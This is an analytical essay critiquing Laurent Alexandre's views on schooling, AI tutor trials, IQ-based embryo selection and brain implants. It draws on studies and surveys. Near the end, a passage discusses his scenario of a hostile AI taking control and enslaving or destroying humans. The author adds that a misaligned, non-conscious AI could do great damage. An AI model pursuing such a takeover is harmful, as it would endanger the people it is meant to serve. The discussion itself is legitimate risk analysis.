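Alexandre's best evidence that school achieves little comes from an expensive reform. From 2017, France halved first-year primary classes in its poorest school districts, to about twelve pupils. In the 2023 article, he reports that the share of pupils in very great difficulty fell from 40% to 37% in French and from 40% to 34% in mathematics. Compared with a control group, pupils in the small classes gained 0.08 standard deviations in French and 0.13 in mathematics. On the IQ scale, where a standard deviation is 15 points, these gains would equal 1.2 and 2 points. With the same gains, a pupil in the middle of the control group would overtake about three in every hundred pupils in that group in French and five in mathematics.

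He is right that this will not transform anyone's prospects, but most school reforms achieve little more. After reviewing 747 randomised trials in education, the economist Matthew Kraft (2020) proposed counting anything between 0.05 and 0.20 standard deviations as a medium effect. Schools can also change more than class size, and a teacher may still use a poor method for teaching reading when a class shrinks from twenty-four children to twelve. France Stratégie's *Scolarités. Le poids des héritages* (2023) reports more hopeful results for nursery school. Social gaps at the end of nursery school have narrowed over the years while results have improved overall, although the gaps remain and partly predict results at the end of primary school.

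### Teaching as medicine

Although he calls school obsolete, Alexandre spends most of the seventh chapter of the 2017 edition on how to improve it. He argues that teachers still trust their intuition, as doctors once did, and that schools should test methods on randomly chosen groups of pupils, as hospitals test treatments. As an example from medicine, he recalls an early AIDS drug, given to the actor Rock Hudson, that specialists were sure worked. When the authorities insisted on a trial, the patients who took the drug died sooner than those who took a placebo.

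This is the soundest proposal in the chapter, though Alexandre underrates earlier research. He complains that the French quarrel over how to teach reading went on without rigorous studies. But in 2000 the US National Reading Panel reviewed controlled experiments on this question and favoured teaching the links between letters and sounds systematically.

He also wants teachers to study neuroscience, and cites an English survey in which 45% of trainee teachers did not believe that thought results from brain activity. This training might protect them from myths such as the idea that people use only 10% of their brains. His randomised trials should first test whether it would also help them teach topics such as fractions.

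The most ambitious part of the programme is personalised teaching. Software would first adapt exercises to each pupil's difficulties. From about 2030, schools would also use brain recordings and the child's genome, preparing for a later stage in which they alter brains directly. Alexandre opposes teaching every child to code, arguing that nobody in 1895 proposed to make every child an electrician. He writes that an ordinary pupil would gain far more from learning to read, summarise and criticise a text. Now that AI writes so much software, this advice looks better than it did in 2017. He also wants a "quotient of complementarity with AI" used alongside IQ. The idea is attractive, but the test would need rewriting with every new generation of models, because the skills that complement a machine depend on what the machine cannot yet do.

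Alexandre's examples of the coming revolution have mostly disappointed. He expected much from free online university courses taught by the best lecturers. Justin Reich and José Ruipérez-Valiente (2019) found that only about 3% of participants in courses from Harvard and MIT finished them in 2017–18. Investors put well over $100 million into Knewton, an American company whose software chose what each pupil should study next. It had millions of users in 2017, but two years later the publisher Wiley bought its assets. The geneticist Craig Venter's company, Human Longevity, planned to sequence a million people a year, and Alexandre expected its database to help match teaching to genes. Venter left in 2018, and the company turned to health checks for wealthy clients. Other researchers have since assembled very large genetic databases, but a polygenic score only predicts roughly how far a pupil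 will go in education. Nobody knows which teaching methods work better for which genes, so a teacher can't use a genome to choose a lesson.

### Trials of AI tutors

Adaptive teaching has had better results since chatbots arrived. Greg Kestin and colleagues (2025) ran a trial with 194 physics students at Harvard, who took one lesson with an AI tutor and another in a well-taught class. The students learned more than twice as much with the tutor, and in less time. However, the trial covered only two lessons, the students were unusually able, and their teachers had written step-by-step solutions for the tutor to follow.

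Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025) tested AI help with mathematics practice on nearly a thousand Turkish secondary-school pupils. Pupils with an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4 did 48% better in practice than pupils without one, but 17% worse in a later exam taken unaided. Pupils whose chatbot gave hints instead of answers did 127% better in practice, but about the same in the exam as pupils without AI. In Nigeria, Martín De Simone and colleagues at the World Bank (2025) tested six weeks of after-school sessions in which pupils used a chatbot with a teacher's guidance. The pupils gained about 0.3 standard deviations, more than the French reform achieved, though the comparison group had no extra lessons.

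These trials used models much weaker than today's. Better models make fewer mistakes, but copying a correct answer teaches a pupil no more than copying a wrong one, so the tutor's design will probably still matter. If good tutors produce similar gains in ordinary schools, Alexandre will have been right about personalised teaching, but it will be harder for him to argue that education is too weak to help.

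### Learning together

In *Avec l'intelligence artificielle, c'est le modèle politique de notre école*, Philippe Meirieu, an honorary professor of education, raises an objection that test scores can't settle. He describes a plan he attributes to enthusiasts for teaching machines, in which AI would tailor instruction to each child while youth workers ran sport and art so that children learned to live together. Meirieu objects that instruction and learning to live together belong in the same activity. He argues that pupils who have to explain an idea to classmates and hear their objections gain a different kind of knowledge than they would by learning it alone with a program. He believes that this shared knowledge holds a democracy together and that school exists to build it.

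Alexandre partly agrees. In the 2017 chapter, he writes that school must also form a community of citizens and that private tuition is a poor way to create one. He rejects the idea of a robot cramming knowledge into an isolated child, and wants charismatic teachers, trained by the organisers of TEDx talks, to pass on a love of learning. In the 2023 article, he gives school further civic tasks, such as protecting free will from addictive technology. Yet he ends the 2017 chapter by raising the possibility that classrooms will close for good within about seventy years, and does not say where citizens would then learn to live together. Meirieu does not show that every lesson has to be collective. A child could practise long division with a tutor and still argue about history with classmates.

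### "Stop Studying"

In *Ne faites plus d'études* (2025), Alexandre and Olivier Babeau turn from school to university. They still assume that institutions change too slowly to prepare anyone for AI, and Alexandre still sorts young people by ability. In his interview with de Pape, he says universities admitted people who were not intelligent enough or not brave enough. The emphasis on courage is new, and so is the remedy. In 2017 he wanted the state to rebuild teaching on scientific lines and to offer Montessori-style education to poor children first. Now he tells individuals to look after themselves, and says that if he were 18, he would start a company at once.

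The essay *(Dés)apprendre avec l'intelligence artificielle générative ?* responds to Alexandre's remark on French radio that ChatGPT was the best teacher he had ever had. It argues that he can judge the chatbot's answers only because he had a long education without it. In support, it cites an MIT experiment in which Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues recorded the brain activity of 54 adults as they wrote essays. Those who used ChatGPT showed weaker connections between brain regions, and 83% of them could not accurately recall what they had written minutes earlier. People who wrote without help until the last session, when they used ChatGPT, did much better. The experiment was small and involved no children, so it is weak evidence about schools, but its results fit those from the Turkish classrooms.

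A more practical objection is that few people who start online courses finish them. A chatbot is more patient and responsive than a video, but it does not make students show up to learn.

Alexandre's latest statements are milder than the book's title. In the interview *Les politiques sont perdus face à l'IA*, he asks universities to redesign their courses so that students learn to work with AI. In Atlantico's *L'IA peut-elle sauver l'école, les profs et les élèves* (2026), he considers AI the best teacher in the world but does not see it as opposed to school, provided that schools demand more of their pupils.

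## Raising human intelligence by selection and implants

Alexandre has decided that school can do little, so he turns to the brain itself. In 2017 he predicted that 2035 would bring a choice between "biological eugenics" and brain implants. Eugenics is the attempt to improve a population's inherited traits. The English scientist Francis Galton coined the word in 1883, but *L'eugénisme* (2021), an opinion of the French national ethics committee (CCNE), points out that the ambition is much older.

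Embryo selection would help only people who are not yet born, and a child conceived in 2035 would not start work until the 2050s. An adult who wanted to keep up in 2035 would need an implant.

### Forecast, advice or warning

Readers disagree about whether Alexandre welcomes this future. The Worldcrunch reviewer thinks he mostly denounces it. Jehin, in Agence Europe's review, finds him generally favourable to transhumanism and suspects that he prefers genetic selection to implants, "at least for the moment". Bouafi, introducing the Arabic version of Alexandre's chapter on school, presents him as a leading advocate of moving beyond the human.

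His own statements on the subject are mixed. In *Les robots font-ils l'amour ?* (2016), a book-length dialogue with the philosopher Jean-Michel Besnier, he says that society is already sliding into eugenics. His reasons are that parents end most pregnancies in which doctors find Down's syndrome, that cheap DNA sequencing will soon reveal far more about a fetus, and that discarding embryos in a dish will trouble people less than abortion does. He calls the return of eugenics a political bomb that nobody noticed, and says that this saddens him. In 2023 he asked in the Revue Politique et Parlementaire whether French intellectuals have the moral right to stop families of modest means from raising their babies' IQ. Yet in the 2023 edition of *La guerre des intelligences*, he uses one section heading to recommend leaving the outcome to chance rather than taking the risk of choosing (as worded in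 the Brazilian translation), and another to insist that connecting the brain to a network must remain optional.

Alexandre's most consistent claim is that enhancement is inevitable. His advice that the state should offer it to everyone depends on that forecast, so anyone who doubts that enhancement will come, or that it will work, has much less reason to accept the advice.

### Universal brains instead of universal income

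Alexandre presents enhancement as a cause for the left. In an article that Worldcrunch published in English, he argues that the knowledge economy benefits people with high IQs and excludes everyone else, and that taxing the winners would not fix the underlying problem. "We don't need a universal income; we need universal brain development," he writes, and he expects the big solutions to come from a neurobiologist instead of an economist like Thomas Piketty. In the 2023 article he calls universal income a nightmare that would leave workers outdone by ChatGPT idle from the end of school until they enter a nursing home.

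He says so few people agree with him because gifted people have made IQ a taboo. They want to keep their monopoly on intelligence, he argues, and brain technology threatens them as the revolution of 1789 threatened the nobility. He expects fear to change their minds. In his account, the bourgeoisie imposed vaccination and hygiene because the microbes of the poor endangered them too, and the elites of 2050 will pay for better brains because they fear revolt.

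Édouard Tétreau in Le Figaro and Laetitia Strauch-Bonart in Le Point objected to these ideas on humanist and religious grounds. In Alexandre's summary, which may not do them justice, they held that intelligence is not crucial and that people are more than their cognitive abilities. He replies that this benevolence hides "a kind of class selfishness" and calls them neuro-conservatives. This criticizes their motives but does not refute their point, since a person can deny that human worth depends on IQ and still want every child to be well taught. Alexandre's better answer is that employers pay for ability regardless of what philosophers think of it, so telling people with few marketable skills that they have equal dignity does not help them earn a living.

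A universal income could reach a dismissed accountant next month, whereas embryo selection could help only the accountant's future children. Alexandre gives no reason why a country could not pay for both. He also compares measuring IQ to monitoring a diabetic's blood sugar, but doctors measure blood sugar because they can treat it with insulin, and he admits that schools have no equivalent yet.

### Choosing among ten embryos

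Embryo selection begins with ordinary in vitro fertilisation (IVF). Doctors give a woman hormones, collect her eggs and fertilise them in a laboratory. After about five days they take a few cells from each embryo and read its DNA. A company then calculates a polygenic score for each embryo, and the parents choose which one to implant.

The expected gain depends on how well the score predicts IQ and on how many embryos there are to choose from. It can be written as

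gain = 15 × √(R² ÷ 2) × k

In this formula, 15 is the standard deviation of IQ, and R² is the share of the differences in IQ that the score accounts for. The formula halves R² because embryos from the same parents vary only about half as much genetically as unrelated people. The last term, k, is how many standard deviations the best of a group typically stands above the group's average, which is 1.54 for ten embryos. With a score that accounts for 5% of the differences, roughly the best available in 2019, the gain is 15 × 0.158 × 1.54, or about 3.6 points over an embryo picked at random.

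| Share of IQ differences the score accounts for | Best of 5 | Best of 10 | Best of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.8 points | 3.6 points | 5.9 points |
| 15% | 4.8 points | 6.3 points | 10.3 points |
| 50% | 8.7 points | 11.5 points | 18.8 points |

Using theory, simulations and data from real families, Ehud Karavani and colleagues (2019) estimated in the journal Cell that the average gain would be about 2.5 IQ points with the scores of the time. They also found that the gain rises very slowly as the number of embryos grows. These are averages, and chance matters much more in any one family. Siblings' IQs typically differ by about 12 points, so with a gain of 3.6 points the chosen child would outscore a randomly chosen sibling only about six times in ten. The real gain is probably even smaller, because polygenic scores predict less well among siblings than among strangers.

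Alexandre has used much larger numbers. In the dialogue with Besnier, he cites the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom for the claim that selection could raise a country's IQ by 60 points within a few decades. Carl Shulman and Bostrom (2014) calculated a gain of up to 65 points, but from choosing the best of ten embryos in each of five successive generations. Their figure for a single generation was 11.5 points, which assumes a score that captures every genetic influence on IQ, as in the bottom row of the table. Five generations take more than a century, so to do it in decades, laboratories would have to grow eggs and sperm from each round of embryos and use them to create the next round without any births, which nobody has done in humans.

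The realistic gain from embryo selection looks small next to the progress Alexandre attributes to machines. He wrote in 2023 that ChatGPT's IQ was rising by three points a month. If so, choosing the best of ten embryos would add only as many points as ChatGPT gained in about five weeks.

### The market and the law

Companies already sell this service. *Embryo selection according to its future IQ ?*, by the French campaign group Alliance VITA, describes Heliospect, an American start-up that promised a gain of more than six IQ points and charged up to $50,000 to test as many as 100 embryos. Alliance VITA opposes the practice and calls that number of embryos unrealistic because doctors would have to collect so many eggs. As the table shows, a couple with 100 embryos could gain about six points with a weak score, but a couple with ten would need a score that accounts for nearly 15% of the differences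 in IQ to gain as much. In 2025 Herasight, which has the same chief executive, Michael Christensen, reported a score in roughly that range. Nucleus Genomics in New York began offering IQ predictions for embryos the same year, for about $6,000.

These companies must test their scores on people already alive, because children selected for IQ are still too young for their outcomes to be known. *Foretelling the Future*, a 2025 review, describes screening embryos with polygenic scores as experimental and notes that most of the data come from modelling. According to *Ethical and social implications of implementing polygenic embryo screening into clinical care*, a 2026 review, fertility clinics do not offer it as standard care, and professional societies have warned that it is not ready. Sellers can also make small gains sound large. In *New tech allows parents to 'score' IVF embryos for desirable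 traits*, Martschenko and Trejo (2026) quote a co-founder of the company Genomic Prediction on the appeal of a child with a "three times higher chance" of admission to MIT, though a tripled chance can still be very small.

French law forbids all this. Doctors may test embryos only when a couple is likely to have a child with a particularly serious and incurable genetic disease. The civil code bans eugenic practices aimed at organising the selection of people, and the penalty can reach thirty years in prison. However, couples can still go abroad. British clinics may not select for IQ either, but the Guardian reported in December 2025 that some patients were getting their embryos' genetic data from their clinics and sending it to an American company to be ranked.

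### What 38% of Americans were asked

To show that demand exists, Alexandre writes in the 2023 article that 38% of Americans want to raise their babies' IQ through biotechnology. He gives no source. The figure matches one in a survey that Meyer, Tan and colleagues (2023) published in Science that February, but their question was not about IQ.

In a January 2022 survey, 6,823 Americans each answered questions about one of three randomly assigned services: embryo selection, gene editing of embryos, or a preparation course for the SAT, an American college entrance test. Respondents had to assume that the service was free and would raise a child's chance of attending one of the country's 100 top-ranked colleges from 3% to 5%. Those asked about embryo selection or gene editing also had to assume that it was safe and that they were already going through IVF. Under these assumptions, 38% said they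 were more likely than not to use embryo selection, compared with 28% for gene editing and 68% for the SAT course.

The survey therefore shows that many Americans would accept a small, free educational advantage if they already had embryos to choose from. Meyer and colleagues did not ask whether people would go through IVF to get that advantage, which is a much bigger step. Others also retold the finding as one about intelligence, including UW Medicine's *Poll*, which described the service as predicting which embryo had "better genetic markers of intelligence". But getting into a good college takes persistence, health and money as well as intelligence, and the genetic scores for education reflect more than IQ.

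In a section heading in the 2023 edition, Alexandre credits ChatGPT with changing American opinion on "intellectual eugenics". If he bases this on the same survey, ChatGPT cannot have caused the change, because the researchers questioned people ten months before it came out. In the 2016 dialogue, by contrast, he cites polling in which only 13% of French people approved of raising children's IQ by acting on the fetus, compared with 38% of Indians and 39% of Chinese.

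One result does support his view that enhancement could spread quickly. Meyer and colleagues told some respondents that nine in ten people having babies used embryo selection, and told others that one in ten did. On average, the first group rated their own likelihood of using it 5 percentage points higher. Parents seem to respond to what they think other parents are doing, so a writer who keeps calling enhancement inevitable may make it slightly more likely.

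### What implants can do

Alexandre told Miailhe that links between brains and computers would radically accelerate AI over the next twenty years. He said Neuralink, Elon Musk's implant company, planned to pass devices through the blood vessels of the neck so that surgeons would not have to open the skull. The devices would then boost neurons and connect them to databases. Neuralink's surgeons instead remove a small piece of skull, and a robot inserts fine threads into the brain. Synchron, a different company, reaches the brain through a vein in the neck.

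Both companies work with patients. By early 2026 Neuralink had given its implant to about twenty people, most of them paralysed, who use it to move a cursor or control a device by thought. Nicholas Card and colleagues (2024) implanted electrodes in a man who had almost lost his speech to a disease of the motor nerves. A computer turned his attempts to speak into words with up to 97.5% accuracy, at about 32 words a minute. This was a great gain for him, but a healthy person talks at around 150 words a minute and would communicate more slowly this way.

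These devices use brain signals to detect what a person is trying to do. Making someone more intelligent would require changing how they reason, and researchers know far less about how to do that. The closest results concern memory. Youssef Ezzyat and colleagues (2018) found that well-timed pulses of current raised recall of word lists by about 15% in 25 epilepsy patients who already had electrodes in their brains for medical reasons. This is evidence that stimulation can help a mental ability, but the patients had a brain disorder and the task was narrow. No published trial has shown that an implant makes healthy people more intelligent, and surgeons would find it hard to justify opening a healthy person's skull to look for such an effect.

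Alexandre's forecast for artificial sight was sound in principle but too optimistic about timing. In 2016 he hoped that retinal implants with tens of thousands of pixels would give blind patients comfortable vision before 2025. In October 2025, Frank Holz and colleagues reported that an implant with 378 pixels had clearly improved the sight of 26 of 32 patients with advanced macular degeneration, many of whom could read letters again.

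An implant also has to compete with a phone, which already lets anyone question a powerful AI without surgery. A healthy buyer would therefore need to gain much more from the implant than access to a database.

### Three futures

The 2017 and 2023 editions both set out three scenarios. In one, which Alexandre calls the great conservative leap backwards, voters who have lost work to AI elect a party that promises to restore the old order and ban enhancement. He doubts the movement would last and calls its supporters "the Amish of intelligence". According to Picard's review of *La Guerre des Intelligences*, they remain a minority while the split between bioconservatives and transhumanists replaces the one between left and right. So far the conservatives have done better than he expected, at least in France, where the law matches their position.

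Another scenario is an international race for intelligence, in which states divided by religion and ethnicity enhance their populations to dominate their rivals. Selection could not give any country much of an advantage soon. IVF accounts for about one American birth in forty. If all those babies gained 3.6 points, their generation's average would rise by about a tenth of a point. A race would become plausible only if IVF became cheap and easy enough for most parents to prefer it. Meyer and colleagues think advances in stem cell research could bring that closer.

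The darkest scenario is a dictatorship over minds, run by technology companies, an autocrat or a single party. Picard quotes the warning that freedom of thought, memories and convictions could all be manipulated. This danger comes partly from Alexandre's own remedy. He wants people to connect their brains to machines so that machines do not dominate them, yet he told Miailhe to expect plots, betrayals and seizures of power within the resulting network. He wants the connection to remain optional, but he also expects parents to see enhancement as their children's only hope, in which case few would feel free to refuse.

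A conscious AI could also take control, and might enslave or destroy humans. As a precedent, Alexandre recalls that *Homo sapiens* eliminated the Neanderthals, who had a developed culture of their own. In the interview with Miailhe, he says hostile AI might emerge in 20, 200 or 2,000 years, and that humanity's best insurance is to stay united and not hand everything over to machines. Consciousness matters less here than he implies. An AI that effectively pursued the wrong goal could do enormous damage even if it weren't conscious, so waiting for signs of consciousness could mean noticing the danger too late.

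### Testart, Besnier and the promises

The biologist Jacques Testart helped bring about the birth of France's first IVF baby in 1982 and became one of the best-known critics of the developments that followed. Gènéthique's *Jacques Testart vs Laurent Alexandre* (2018) summarises a debate between them in the weekly La Vie. Testart calls eugenics "another word for transhumanism". Alexandre accepts much of this but distinguishes negative eugenics, in which doctors check an embryo for defects before implanting it, from positive eugenics, in which they choose the best of several embryos or alter an embryo's DNA. Testart answers that ranking embryos does both, and that having many embryos outside the body makes selection far more eugenic than abortion.

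Testart is right about the technique, because a clinic that ranks ten embryos for disease can rank them for IQ from the same DNA. Only a rule about which traits clinics may consider prevents them from doing both. France has such a rule, which suggests that a country can allow selection against disease without going on to allow selection for IQ. Alexandre's main reply is that countries that hold back will fall behind. Testart says that falling behind in a race towards disaster may help people survive, and wants citizens' conventions organised by the United Nations to set legal limits for the whole world. Those limits would remove the fear of foreign rivals if every country complied, but Alexandre thinks that will not happen.

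Besnier does not oppose technology. In the dialogue, he accepts Rousseau's definition of humans as beings who can perfect themselves, but he doubts that perfection means higher scores. He cites Plato's *Protagoras*, in which Prometheus gives humans fire and technical skill, and Zeus has to add the art of politics to keep them from destroying one another. Besnier takes this to mean that people must argue about what their techniques are for. He finds Alexandre's "fetishisation" of IQ archaic because it reduces people to something measurable.

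Alexandre replies that the American technology giants are already shaping the humanity of tomorrow, whether Besnier likes it or not. If so, that is a reason to take up Besnier's argument sooner. Alexandre is more convincing when he challenges the distinction between repair and enhancement. He says that a vaccinated person is already enhanced, and that no court in 2080 will jail a blind person for having an artificial retina that works better than a natural eye. Besnier has no rule for such cases, but they begin with an illness, whereas a healthy embryo with an average score has nothing to repair.

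*Transhumanisme*, an opinion piece in CNRS Le journal, attacks the forecasts themselves. The French research agency published it on its website, but not as its official position. The piece calls Alexandre a "zealous apostle" and argues that fifty years of progress in understanding the brain have produced few treatments. It links the promises to an economy that attracts investment by announcing the end of disease and death. Alexandre usually answers sceptics that experts have been too cautious, and he cites the Google co-founder Sergey Brin, who admitted in 2017 that AI was advancing faster than anyone had forecast. Brin was right about AI, and its progress may help researchers design better implants. But engineers can test a new AI model in days, whereas a brain implant takes years of trials and a selected embryo takes two decades to grow up.

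### Who would gain first

Alexandre promises an "ultra-egalitarian society" once technology has evened out intelligence. However, he concedes in a heading in the 2023 edition that progress towards equality will begin with "an explosion of inequalities". In a later interview with the Revue Politique et Parlementaire, he plays this down, saying that access will not be a problem because these technologies will be cheap. He expects brain implants to spread as mobile phones did, from a luxury to something almost everyone owns.

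The comparison works for chips but not for surgery, and even less well for IVF, where much of the cost is doctors, drugs and laboratory staff. Early buyers would also tend to be people who already have advantages. In the survey by Meyer and colleagues, respondents with a university degree put their likelihood of using embryo selection at 48% on average, and those without one at 40%, even though the service was free. The researchers warn that such gains could accumulate over generations, as inherited wealth does. Polygenic scores also predict less well for people without European ancestry, so some families would get less for the same price.

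A state could correct part of this by paying for embryo selection, as France already pays for IVF for infertile couples. But making selection free for everyone would not close the gap. Suppose one couple's children would average 90 on an IQ test and another's 110. If both couples use the same genetic score to choose the best of ten embryos, their children would average about 93.6 and 113.6, still 20 points apart. To narrow the gap, the state would have to offer selection to some parents and refuse it to others, and Alexandre does not say which parents he would refuse.

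An implant could in principle work more like glasses, which help people with the worst eyesight most. If it gave everyone the same excellent memory, people with poor memories would gain the most. Alexandre's egalitarian argument therefore fits implants much better than embryo selection, although embryo selection is the one companies can already sell.
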